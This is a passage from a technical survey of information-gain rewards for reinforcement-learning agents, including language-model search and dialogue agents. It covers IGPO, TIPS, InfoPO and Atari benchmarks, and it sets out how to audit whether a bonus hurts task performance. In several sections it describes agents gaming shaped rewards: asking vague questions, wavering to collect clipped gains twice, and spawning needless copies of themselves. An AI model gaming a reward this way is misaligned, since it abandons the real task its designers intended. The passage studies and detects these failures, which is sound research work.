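| | Door is locked | Door is unlocked | Average, weighted by the new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads "locked" | 0.11 | −1.89 | 0.058 |
| Sensor reads "unlocked" | −0.38 | 1.62 | 0.237 |

The averages in the last column are the Bayesian surprises of the two readings, and the average of those surprises is the information gain. The reward for a known answer is therefore one sample of a quantity whose average is the information gain about that answer. This is exact only if the model updates by Bayes' rule and its probabilities match how often each answer is correct, which is not a safe assumption for a language model.

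A single sample is more useful to a designer than the average because it is negative when a false reading misleads the agent, whereas Bayesian surprise is positive even then. The reward is also zero for irrelevant facts, such as the number that inspection B reveals in the two-door task. The total reward is limited, because the gains over an attempt add up to the change in ln p from start to finish. An agent that begins with p = 0.01 can therefore collect at most 4.6 nats.

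However, this reward requires the designer to know the answer to every training question, so an agent searching a maze for an unknown goal could not use it. The agent doesn't need the answers after training.

### IGPO

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, added this reward to GRPO. Their method, IGPO, averages the log-probability over the L tokens of the answer:

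ln p(answer) = (1/L) × Σ ln p(token | history and earlier tokens of the answer)

The IGPO reward is the average gain in log-probability per token of the answer. If the probability of each token in a four-token answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the log-probability of the whole answer rises by 1.88 nats, but the reward is 0.47.

The method normalizes the gains of all turns in a group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It normalizes the final scores separately. Each turn then receives the sum of its own gain, all later gains and the final score. The method computes the probabilities for all turns together, so it lengthens a training step by less than 0.02%.

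IGPO has no explicit bonus weight η, but its normalization sets one implicitly. After normalization, the gain of one turn has the same standard deviation as the final score. If an attempt has nine searches with uncorrelated gains, the standard deviation of their sum is three times as large. The normalization also scales up small gains, as VIME's running median does. When the searches in a group change ln p by only a thousandth, their normalized rewards are as large as those of searches that settle the question.

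Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a live search engine, using 16 attempts per question and up to ten turns per attempt. They tested the models on seven question sets, three of which were not used in training, and scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The 7B model averaged 60.2 with IGPO and 51.9 with GRPO. The 3B model, which more often fails all 16 attempts at a question, averaged 48.9 with IGPO and 32.3 with GRPO.

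These scores measure the external objective, so they show a real gain. Another test suggests that the gain came from better searching. Wang and colleagues took questions that both 7B agents had answered correctly, deleted the final answers from the attempts, and asked another model to infer them from the rest. It succeeded for 92.0% of the IGPO attempts and 89.0% of the GRPO attempts.

The main reported weakness of IGPO comes from the reference answers. One training question asked who wrote *Childhood*, a title that several authors have used. An agent found Nathalie Sarraute, a correct answer, but the reference answer was a different author, and the turn received a reward of −0.81. The typical probability the model assigned to a token in the reference answer had fallen by more than half. GRPO would also have marked the answer wrong, but IGPO additionally penalized the search that found it.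 Overall, IGPO scored below GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions.

Several methods vary the idea. *IG-Search* (2026) calculates a gain for each search and applies it only to the words of the query. With a 3B model, its answers exactly matched the reference answers for 43.0% of questions on average, 1.6 points more than the best method that scored whole attempts and 0.9 points more than another method that scored steps. Training took about 6.4% longer. *StepSearch* (2025) subtracts a penalty for redundant results from the gain and rewards queries that match reference keywords, which someone has to supply. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to choose which unfinished attempts to continue, so more training samples branch off from promising searches. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) uses information gain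 in distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger one.

### TIPS and the last turn

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, designed a similar reward as potential-based shaping, so that it would leave the best policy unchanged. The potential of a history S is

Φ(S) = ln Σ p(accepted answer | S)

where the sum runs over all accepted answers, which helps when a question has several and someone has listed them. A frozen copy of the agent, the *teacher*, supplies the probabilities. The reward for turn k is

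η × [Φ(after turn k) − Φ(before turn k)]

There is no discounting, and Xie and colleagues set the potential to zero at the end of the attempt. The rewards from turn k onward therefore add up to −η × Φ(before turn k), whatever the agent does next.

Setting the final potential to zero gives all attempts at a question the same total bonus, and only the timing differs. Since Φ is the logarithm of a probability, it is negative until the answer is certain, and the last turn's bonus makes up the difference from zero. Even an agent that has learned nothing and still gives the answer a probability of 0.01 receives 4.6η at the end.

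Without this last step, the reward could be higher for a worse agent, because the logarithm penalizes near-zero probabilities of the correct answer far more than the external reward does. Suppose one search strategy ends with a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer on half the questions and 0.001 on the rest. Another ends with 0.4 on every question. If the agents answer according to these probabilities, the first is right 45% of the time and the second 40%. The average of ln p is −3.51 for the first and −0.92 for the second, so the combined reward is higher for the second at any η above 0.02. IGPO has no such correction, so its reward has this distortion even before normalization.

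Xie and colleagues trained with PPO, which compares each return with a learned estimate of the expected return at that point. The agents could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to four times per question. On the seven question sets that Wang and colleagues also used, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 37.3% to 41.7% for the 7B model and from 30.2% to 33.6% for the 3B model. Across five models from two families, the relative improvement ranged from 7% to 34%. The teacher's scoring added about 12% to the computation.

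The best policy is guaranteed to be the same at any η and with any fixed teacher, but how well the agents learned depended on both. Xie and colleagues recommend an η that keeps the average reward per turn at about 0.2, where a correct answer earns 1. When they held the average between 0.3 and 1, the results for three models ranged from 3.4% worse than without a bonus to 3.1% better. With a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the teacher, the 7B agent reached 29.0%, compared with 37.3% without a bonus. A lagged copy of the agent, refreshed about every 200 training steps, worked best as the teacher.

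Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the model and the questions are the same. With plain GRPO, Wang's 7B agent had an average F1 of 51.9 and Xie's had 35.5, after its training collapsed. With TIPS, Xie's agent reached 51.2, still slightly below the score of Wang's agent without any information reward. The two groups used different search tools, numbers of attempts and limits on turns, and these differences evidently mattered more than the reward.

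### What normalizing within a group does to the guarantee

Combining TIPS's reward with GRPO's normalization generally voids the guarantee, because subtracting the group's mean from every turn changes the total reward by an amount that depends on the number of turns.

Suppose two attempts at the same question both raise the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.4. One does so in a single search, while the other takes two searches and raises it to 0.2 with the first.

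| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gains (nats) | 1.39 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Total | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Normalized gains | 1.41 | −0.71, −0.71 |
| Normalized total | 1.41 | −1.41 |

The program discourages both searches in the second attempt, even though each doubled the probability of the correct answer. Adding TIPS's last turn doesn't help, because the normalized totals are then 1.82 and −1.82 even though the raw total is 2.30 for each attempt.

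Subtracting the mean gain penalizes every turn by that amount. A penalty may be useful if the designer wants short searches, but here the designer did not choose its size. If the searches in a group are misleading on average, the mean gain is negative, so the penalty becomes a bonus and a search that finds nothing gets a positive normalized reward. The penalty cancels only when all attempts have the same number of turns. Dividing by the standard deviation is less serious, since it mainly changes the weight from one question to the next, and the guarantee holds at any fixed weight.

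Adding up each attempt's rewards before comparing attempts would avoid the problem but also remove the benefit. When TIPS's last turn is included, every attempt at a question has the same total bonus, so the bonus drops out of the comparison and the program again learns nothing from a group of failures. Any method that learns from such a group must rank some failures above others, and the external reward provides no basis for that ranking. TIPS works with PPO because the learned estimate of returns is imperfect, and the earlier rewards make up for some of its errors. An exact estimate would cancel the bonus too.

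### ΔBelief-RL and clipped rewards

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained agents to play Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. A second language model gave the answers. In their method, ΔBelief-RL, b is the probability that the agent assigns to the secret word, and each turn has the reward

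outcome + η × max(ln b after the turn − ln b before it, 0) − penalties

The outcome is 2 if the agent eventually guesses the word and 0 if it doesn't. The penalties are 0.05 for every turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The program compares each turn with the same turn in the 16 attempts of its group.

After preliminary training on example games, the agents had these success rates on 433 new words:

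| | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without the belief reward | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

Auzina and colleagues also report the last figure as 35.7% elsewhere in the paper. The agents trained with the belief reward also did better in games they had not trained on. In a murder mystery with a few suspects, the 4B agent's single-attempt success rate was 28.5 percentage points higher than that of the agent trained without the reward. In a simulated customer-service task, the difference was 11 points. This is good evidence that the reward taught a general skill, although language models played the users throughout.

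Training went best with an information-reward weight of η = 0.1 and was stable at 0.05, but it collapsed at 0.5 and above, probably because the belief changes were so large. They ranged from about −22 to 24 nats in a single turn. The largest increase therefore adds a reward of 12 at η = 0.5, six times the reward for winning the game, compared with 2.4 at η = 0.1, about the same as winning.

However, a small η limits the bonus's influence only in groups where something besides the belief changes varies. When all 16 attempts fail with the same penalties, only their belief changes differ. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels η, so the updates are as large at 0.01 as at 0.1.

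The formula counts increases in belief and ignores decreases. If the probability of the secret word goes from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1 and up to 0.4 again, the formula counts the same increase twice.

| | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw change (nats) | 1.39 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Clipped change (nats) | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

The raw changes add up to the same reward as going straight to 0.4, but the clipped changes add up to twice as much, so an agent that maximizes the clipped sum does better by taking the detour. At η = 0.1, the detour adds 0.139 to the reward and the published penalties for its two extra turns total 0.10, so a small incentive remains unless the agent repeats a question. Clipping also brings back a form of the noisy-TV problem. If unreliable answers move ln b up or down by 0.5 at random, the raw reward averages zero, but the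 clipped reward averages 0.25 per turn for as long as the agent keeps asking.

However, clipping gave the best training results in Auzina and colleagues' comparison. Unclipped changes, a function that compresses large changes in both directions, and changes measured against an older copy of the agent all did worse. A version that kept only increases and then rescaled them came close. The agents also showed no sign of wavering. As training went on, they asked fewer questions per game and repeated themselves less than agents trained without the belief reward.

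The way the program assigns credit probably explains this. Each turn receives the final outcome and its own change in belief, but not the changes in later turns. A question that lowers the belief therefore gets no credit for a later recovery, and it compares badly with questions that raised the belief at the same point in other attempts, so the agent has no incentive to set up a recovery. Clipping removes drops of up to 22 nats, which could otherwise outweigh the outcome.

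A drawback of this design is that a question gets credit only through the outcome of the game if it is useless on its own but makes the next question decisive. Greedy exploration has the same weakness.

Xie and colleagues found the reverse in a setting where each turn receives credit for later rewards. They tested a version of TIPS, called history-max, that discards negative changes. It gave 35.2% exact answers, compared with 40.9% for full TIPS and 37.3% for no bonus. The name suggests a reward for exceeding the highest belief so far. Such a reward would add up to 1.39 in the example and leave no incentive to waver, but the agent would not learn which searches had misled it. The two results are compatible, since clipping seems tolerable unless the program adds up rewards across turns.

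### InfoPO, which needs no answer

Kong and colleagues dropped the requirement for a known answer. They were interested in users who leave out important details, such as someone who asks for a flight next week without giving a date or a budget. Their method, InfoPO, rewards a turn if the reply to it changes what the agent does next:

reward = (1/L) × [ln p(next action | history, reply) − ln p(next action | history, "No information found.")]

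The next action is the one the agent took, and L is its length in tokens. The program calculates the probability of that action twice, once with the real reply and once with the placeholder. This made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

A finding can help with a task only if it might change a decision, so this reward is closer to Howard's value of information than a count of bits is. But it doesn't measure whether the new decision is better. If the agent asks whether to continue in English or French, the reply may change every word of its next message without helping the user book a flight.

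Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, which is the information gain about one from observing the other. The proof differs from the program in two ways. It leaves out the division by L, and it compares the agent's action with the average of what the agent would do over all possible replies, not with what it would do after the placeholder. With a placeholder, the expected reward before the division is

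mutual information + D(average behaviour ‖ behaviour after the placeholder)

The extra term is never negative, so the program overestimates the information. If a user always replies "please continue", the reply carries no information, but the agent still receives a reward if it would have acted differently after reading the placeholder "No information found." Kong and colleagues tried four placeholders, including random tokens, and the average reward stayed between 0.19 and 0.22. The placeholder's wording therefore has little effect on the average reward, but all four may overestimate the information by a similar amount.

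### The minimum of information

A second theorem in the paper concerns how much information an agent needs. Suppose the user has one of M equally likely intents and the agent must identify it with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The expected total of the rewards, as the proof defines them, must then be at least

ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability δ.

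An agent that must identify one of 100 equally likely intents starts with ln 100 = 4.61 nats of uncertainty. If it succeeds 90% of the time, it can still have up to 0.33 nats of uncertainty about whether its guess is right, and up to 0.1 × ln 99 = 0.46 nats about which of the other 99 intents is correct if it isn't. It must therefore have gained at least about 3.8 nats of information. Since it knew nothing about the intent beforehand, that information must have come from the replies and must show up in its actions.

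The condition is necessary but not sufficient. An agent could gain well over 3.8 nats of information about a user's taste in music, act on it, and still guess the intent correctly only once in 100 tries. The theorem shows that an agent without enough information must fail, but it gives no reason to expect that more information will bring success, so it can't justify maximizing the reward. Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument for IGPO has the same limitation, since it shows only that more information gain reduces a lower bound on the error rate.

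### Training on information alone

Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO on 13 measures from three benchmarks, which covered tasks such as travel planning, programming with a partner and customer service. They also trained agents without external reward, as Wang and colleagues had done with IGPO.

| | Untrained | Other training method | Information reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO, Qwen2.5-3B (F1) | | 32.3 | 34.6 | 48.9 |
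| IGPO, Qwen2.5-7B (F1) | | 51.9 | 53.5 | 60.2 |
| InfoPO, Qwen2.5-7B (average score) | 0.267 | 0.410 | 0.312 | 0.455 |
| InfoPO, Qwen3-4B (average score) | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.319 | 0.481 |

The other method is GRPO with only external reward in IGPO's case, and the best competing reinforcement-learning method in InfoPO's. InfoPO's average mixes success rates with accumulated rewards, and one of those rewards, which reaches 1.9, makes up nearly a third of the total for the 7B model. The gap between 0.455 and 0.312 remains without that reward.

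Agents trained with IGPO's reward alone did slightly better than those trained with external reward alone. Agents trained with InfoPO's reward alone did much worse than those trained with both that and the external reward, and the 4B agent was no better than before training. The tasks differ, but the most likely reason is that IGPO's reward uses the correct answer and InfoPO's does not. The IGPO result shows that its reward is a good substitute for the external one on questions with short factual answers. Wang and colleagues also conclude that this reward is not subject to reward hacking, but their result is little evidence about information rewards in general.

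### The variance gate and generic questions

To keep InfoPO's agents on task, the program multiplies the normalized information reward by η and by a *gate*, which depends on how much the external reward varies within the group:

gate = 1 / (1 + exp(σ/T))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the external rewards, and T is a constant. If all attempts score the same, σ is zero and the gate is 0.5, its highest value. The gate falls as the scores differ more, so that the external reward dominates once it separates good attempts from bad ones.

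Kong and colleagues checked whether agents would exploit the reward by asking generic questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", which invite long replies. They compared these with targeted questions that ask for a specific detail the task needs, such as an order number.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
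| Generic questions among the top 10% | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward of a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward of a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions had the higher average reward, and conversations were about 30% longer. Removing the gate also lowered the 7B model's average score from 0.455 to 0.400. The information reward alone therefore encourages vague questions, and the gate largely prevents agents from learning to ask them. Results were stable when the weight η was between 0.1 and 0.5, but much worse when it was 2.

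The gate falls almost to zero on only one of the three benchmarks, although Kong and colleagues write that it approaches zero as the external rewards spread out. That is the customer-service benchmark, where T is 0.05. On the other two, T is 0.5. Since σ is at most about 0.5 for rewards between 0 and 1, the gate there only falls from 0.5 to about 0.27.

A larger problem is that the gate responds only to differences between scores. It opens fully when all five attempts fail, as intended, but also when all five succeed. The external reward then contributes nothing to the update, and the information reward alone determines it. An agent that has mastered a task is therefore still rewarded for seeking replies that change its behaviour, and may unlearn what worked. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, the information reward's share of the updates shrank during training, but the agents were still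 far from mastering most of the tasks. A gate that also took account of the average external reward could switch the information reward off when all attempts succeed and keep it on when all fail.

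## Testing whether the external objective has suffered

The total reward can rise while the agent gets worse at its task, however the designer combines the two rewards. This has three main causes. With a *faulty estimator*, the agent earns the bonus for something other than information, such as noise. With a *wrong weight*, the information is real, but η makes the bonus outweigh the external reward the agent gives up for it. With *slow learning*, the agent has not yet found the policy that maximises the total reward.

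### External return against fair baselines

The designer should score external return alone, in separate evaluation episodes. Adding up the external reward from all of training also helps, because the final score omits temporary losses. So does looking at the worst episodes, because experiments that lose a lot of external reward are rare and an average can hide them.

The evaluation should use the step limits that the agent will face in practice. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents before and after reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. The trained agents did much better when they had many turns, but their lead shrank under tight limits and reversed on some tasks. An information bonus gives an agent another reason to take extra turns, so a generous limit can hide harm to the external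 objective.

The two baselines are the same program with η = 0 and one with simple random exploration, often *ε-greedy*, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. All agents need equal tuning and equal data, counting any steps spent only on exploring. If a designer tries 20 settings with a bonus and one without, and all 21 are equally good, the best score will come from a bonus run 95% of the time. Repeating the chosen settings with new random seeds removes this advantage.

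An external return below the baselines is a bad result. If the learning curve has levelled off, the likely cause is the weight on the information-gain reward or the estimator of information gain. If the curve is still rising, the agent may only be learning slowly.

### Sixty Atari games

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) ran such a comparison on 60 Atari games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, first presented in 2020. Every agent trained with the Rainbow algorithm for 200 million frames per game, and the scores are averages of five runs. Four agents each had a different bonus: RND, ICM, CTS or PixelCNN. The last two are *pseudo-count* bonuses, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens and reward the rare ones. All four agents also used ε-greedy, so an agent with ε-greedy alone served as both baselines. A sixth agent, NoisyNets,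 explored through random noise in its network's weights. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as is usual.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
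| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Up'n Down | 38,976 | 22,559 | 14,959 | 21,800 | 24,751 | 43,346 |

The first four games have sparse rewards and were considered hard to explore, and the last two were considered easy. All four bonuses helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, but there were no similar gains in the other hard games or the rest of the suite. RND's final score was higher than ε-greedy's in 25 of the 60 games, lower in 34 and equal in one, though many of the differences are small. NoisyNets, which has no bonus, beat ε-greedy in 44 games.

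The result of such a test depends on the baseline as much as on the bonus. In Burda and colleagues' tests with PPO, the agent without a bonus scored close to zero in Venture and Private Eye, so RND looked essential. With Rainbow, ε-greedy alone outscored RND in both games. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's memory, which replays important experiences more often, may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus.

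They also checked whether tuning on one hard game had caused the poor results. They retuned CTS and RND on five other games, mostly easy ones, and the best weight for CTS fell to a fifth of its earlier value. Scores improved in the tuning games, but not in other easy games. When training was extended to a billion frames, scores in the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND in Montezuma's Revenge gained from the extra data. Chen and colleagues' later Atari results for RND are consistent with these findings.

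### Sweeping the weight

A single comparison cannot show whether the bonus itself is bad or just badly weighted. The designer should train with the bonus weight η set to 0 and to several positive values, using several seeds for each, and plot the external return against η. If the return peaks at a moderate weight and then falls, the higher weights are too large. If no positive weight gives a higher return than η = 0, either the task needs no bonus or the estimator is faulty.

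*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) tests several weights for the information reward in a language-model agent that searches for answers. Average accuracy on seven question sets was 29.9% without the reward, 34.6% at a weight of 0.6, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1.0. The partial recovery at 1.0 is hard to explain by the weight and may be chance, in which case the best weight could be something other than 0.6. At 0.6, the agent learned more slowly at first than the agent without the reward but ended with higher accuracy, as one would expect if the distortion was temporary.

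A weight that works well in one system is a poor guide to the right weight for another. In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), an agent that works from images and text did best at weights between 0.1 and 0.3, but its curiosity bonus has a different scale. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) found that halving or doubling the bonus in one simulated science task mainly changed how fast the agent learned.

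The effect of the weight can depend on the network, even in the same task. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested agents that had to find and remember an invisible path. Over a tenfold range of weights, the success rate rose from 0.300 to 0.475 with one type of memory network and fell from 0.175 to 0.133 with another.

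### Planting a useless source of information

To tell whether a loss in external return comes from the information-gain estimator or from its weight η, the designer can add two screens to the environment. One shows facts that the model can learn but that are irrelevant to the task, and the other shows static. Neither should change the best achievable external return. The designer then compares the share of steps that the agent spends at each screen with the share for an agent with η = 0, which may pass the screens by chance.

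If the agent spends extra time at the static, this indicates that its information-gain estimator is faulty, whereas extra time at the facts indicates that the estimator works but the information-gain reward is weighted too heavily. Keeping the facts the same across episodes tests for temporary distortion, and changing them every episode tests for lasting distortion. Kong and colleagues' count of generic questions serves a similar purpose for language-model agents.

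Linke and colleagues measured attention in this way, without external reward. Their agent repeatedly chose which of four quantities to predict: one constant, one drifting, and two noisy with a fixed average. When the predictors had a fixed learning rate, an agent rewarded for Bayesian surprise kept choosing the noisy quantities, which is the sign of a faulty estimator. The agent mainly chose the drifting quantity when each predictor adjusted its own learning rate.

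### Removing the bonus

To check for lasting distortion, the designer makes two copies of the trained agent and trains both for the same number of further steps, one with the bonus and one with η = 0.

- If external return rises only without the bonus, the bonus was holding it down, through either the weight or the estimator.
- If both copies improve equally, learning was slow.
- If external return falls without the bonus, the agent may still have needed it to explore.

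The copy without the bonus needs time to adjust, because its value estimates still include bonuses it will no longer receive. The test also cannot detect permanent damage the agent has already done.

Training agents without the bonus from the start can show whether it helped at some point in training, but not whether it was hurting performance by the end. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, for example, agents without a bonus levelled off at a lower score, so the bonus was useful at some point.

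### Bonus share and episode length

The bonus's share of total reward and the length of episodes are both worth plotting throughout training. If the bonus's share stays high after the model has stopped improving, this suggests that the estimator, or a rescaling rule such as VIME's running median, is keeping it high. If the share rises and external return falls while the model is still learning, the bonus's weight is probably too high. If the share is small and external return is low but still rising, the low return is probably due to slow learning.

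Longer episodes can mean that the agent is collecting bonuses instead of finishing the task. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) reports a related failure in a language-model agent that could delegate parts of a task to copies of itself. When the bonus was the number of copies that succeeded, the agent launched many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and the time per training step grew uncontrollably. A bonus based on the copies' success rate avoided this.

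Long episodes alone don't prove that a bonus has hurt the external objective, since agents without one can also run to the step limit. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small penalty for each step off the invisible path, every agent without a bonus stopped exploring, stayed on safe squares until the 128-step limit, and never succeeded. Either of the study's two novelty bonuses got most of the agents with memory exploring again.

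### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A robot in a simulated office earns 1 for each parcel it delivers. An episode ends when the robot returns to its dock, or after 500 steps. A noticeboard shows new notices in every episode. The robot's model can learn them, but they have nothing to do with parcels. The weight on the information-gain bonus is 0.5 per bit.

| Training steps | External return | Information (bits) | Total reward | Bonus share | Episode length |
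|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3 | 4 | 5 | 40% | 210 |
| 4 million | 6 | 4 | 8 | 25% | 240 |
| 6 million | 5 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 330 |
| 8 million | 4 | 16 | 12 | 67% | 450 |

After 4 million steps, external return falls by a third while total return rises by half, so someone who saw only the total would think that training was going well.

The designer trains the baselines with equal data and tuning, using five seeds each. External return averages 5.1 without the bonus (η = 0) and 5.4 with tuned random exploration. With the bonus, it averages 5.6 at η = 0.02, 7.0 at η = 0.1, 4.0 at η = 0.5 and 1.5 at η = 2. The bonus therefore raises external return at η = 0.1 and lowers it at η = 0.5.

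Next, the designer checks for slow learning. The policy trained at η = 0.1 delivers 7 parcels and gains 3 bits per episode, measured from the same saved copy of the model's beliefs. At η = 0.5, its combined return would be 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 8.5, compared with 12 for the policy that reads notices, so the learning program has found the policy that the formula rewards more. The two policies have equal combined returns when 7 + 3η = 4 + 16η, which gives η of about 0.23. Above that weight, the policy that reads notices has the higher combined return.

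The designer then retrains the robot at η = 0.5 with two screens added, one showing changing facts and the other static. The robot spends 30% of its time at the screen with facts and 1% at the static, while a robot trained with η = 0 spends 1% at each. The estimator is therefore not counting noise as information. The designer also trains two copies of the original robot for another million steps, and external return is 3.9 for the copy with the bonus and 6.8 for the copy without it. The weight η is causing the loss, and the designer can fix it by retraining at η = 0.1 or by lowering η to zero once the robot delivers parcels reliably. If the robot had watched the static, the designer should have repaired the estimator before changing η.

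### Later benchmarks

Recent comparisons support the conclusion of Ali Taïga and colleagues that the value of a bonus depends on the task. In the clearest of these, Malegaonkar and colleagues tested six network designs with each of two novelty bonuses and without a bonus, using ten seeds for each combination. On the invisible path, when the agent received an external reward only at the goal, one bonus raised the success rate of a network called RetNet from 0.16 to 0.56. When the agent also received an external reward for each step of progress along the path, RetNet's success rate was 0.75 without a bonus and 0.61 with the same bonus. In a task with nothing to explore, where the agent had to repeat a sequence it had been shown, neither bonus made a substantial difference.

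*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four bonuses in MiniGrid. A bonus based on visit counts worked best when the agent received a compact description of the grid, but did much worse when the agent saw images. A bonus for varied actions was less affected by the switch to images. *From Curiosity to Competence* likewise found that no bonus was best in every grid world, and that random events and fatal dangers changed which ones worked well.

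Results also depend on how a bonus is implemented. *RLeXplore* compared its own versions of several bonuses with earlier published results. On a large MiniGrid task with a key and a door, its versions of ICM and RND both raised success from the published 0% to 60%, but its version of another bonus, RIDE, lowered it from 25% to 12%. *ARM-FM* (2025) adapted its code from RLeXplore and found that ICM consistently beat RND on tasks of this kind, although the two had tied in RLeXplore's test. A ranking from a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence, even for the same bonuses on a similar task.

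### What the benchmarks leave open about information gain

Most of these studies test bonuses for novelty or prediction error. The bonus in RLeXplore most similar to information gain is ensemble disagreement, and neither Ali Taïga's group nor Kayal's tested an information-gain bonus. Linke's, Keller's and Joseph's groups did test bonuses based on information, but they trained agents without external reward, so they could not show whether those bonuses reduce the external reward agents earn. Sukhija and colleagues trained agents with both an information bonus and external reward, but in tasks where most of what the agent can learn is useful.

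Results for novelty bonuses may not hold for information gain. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will ring once, at an unknown time, or never. At the start, an agent must choose permanently between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. The other keeps the display running, with random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. Over a long enough period, an agent that maximizes a count-based bonus always chooses the display, and so does one that maximizes discounted prediction error. An agent that maximizes discounted information gain always chooses to learn whether the alarm will ever ring.

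Even two measures of belief change can favour different choices. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the bonus is instead the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities, the first option yields 1.875 and the second yields 3, or 1 per step, so this bonus favours the option that teaches the agent less. Their examples assume perfect planning and no external reward, so they cannot show which bonus would cause the smaller loss in a real task.
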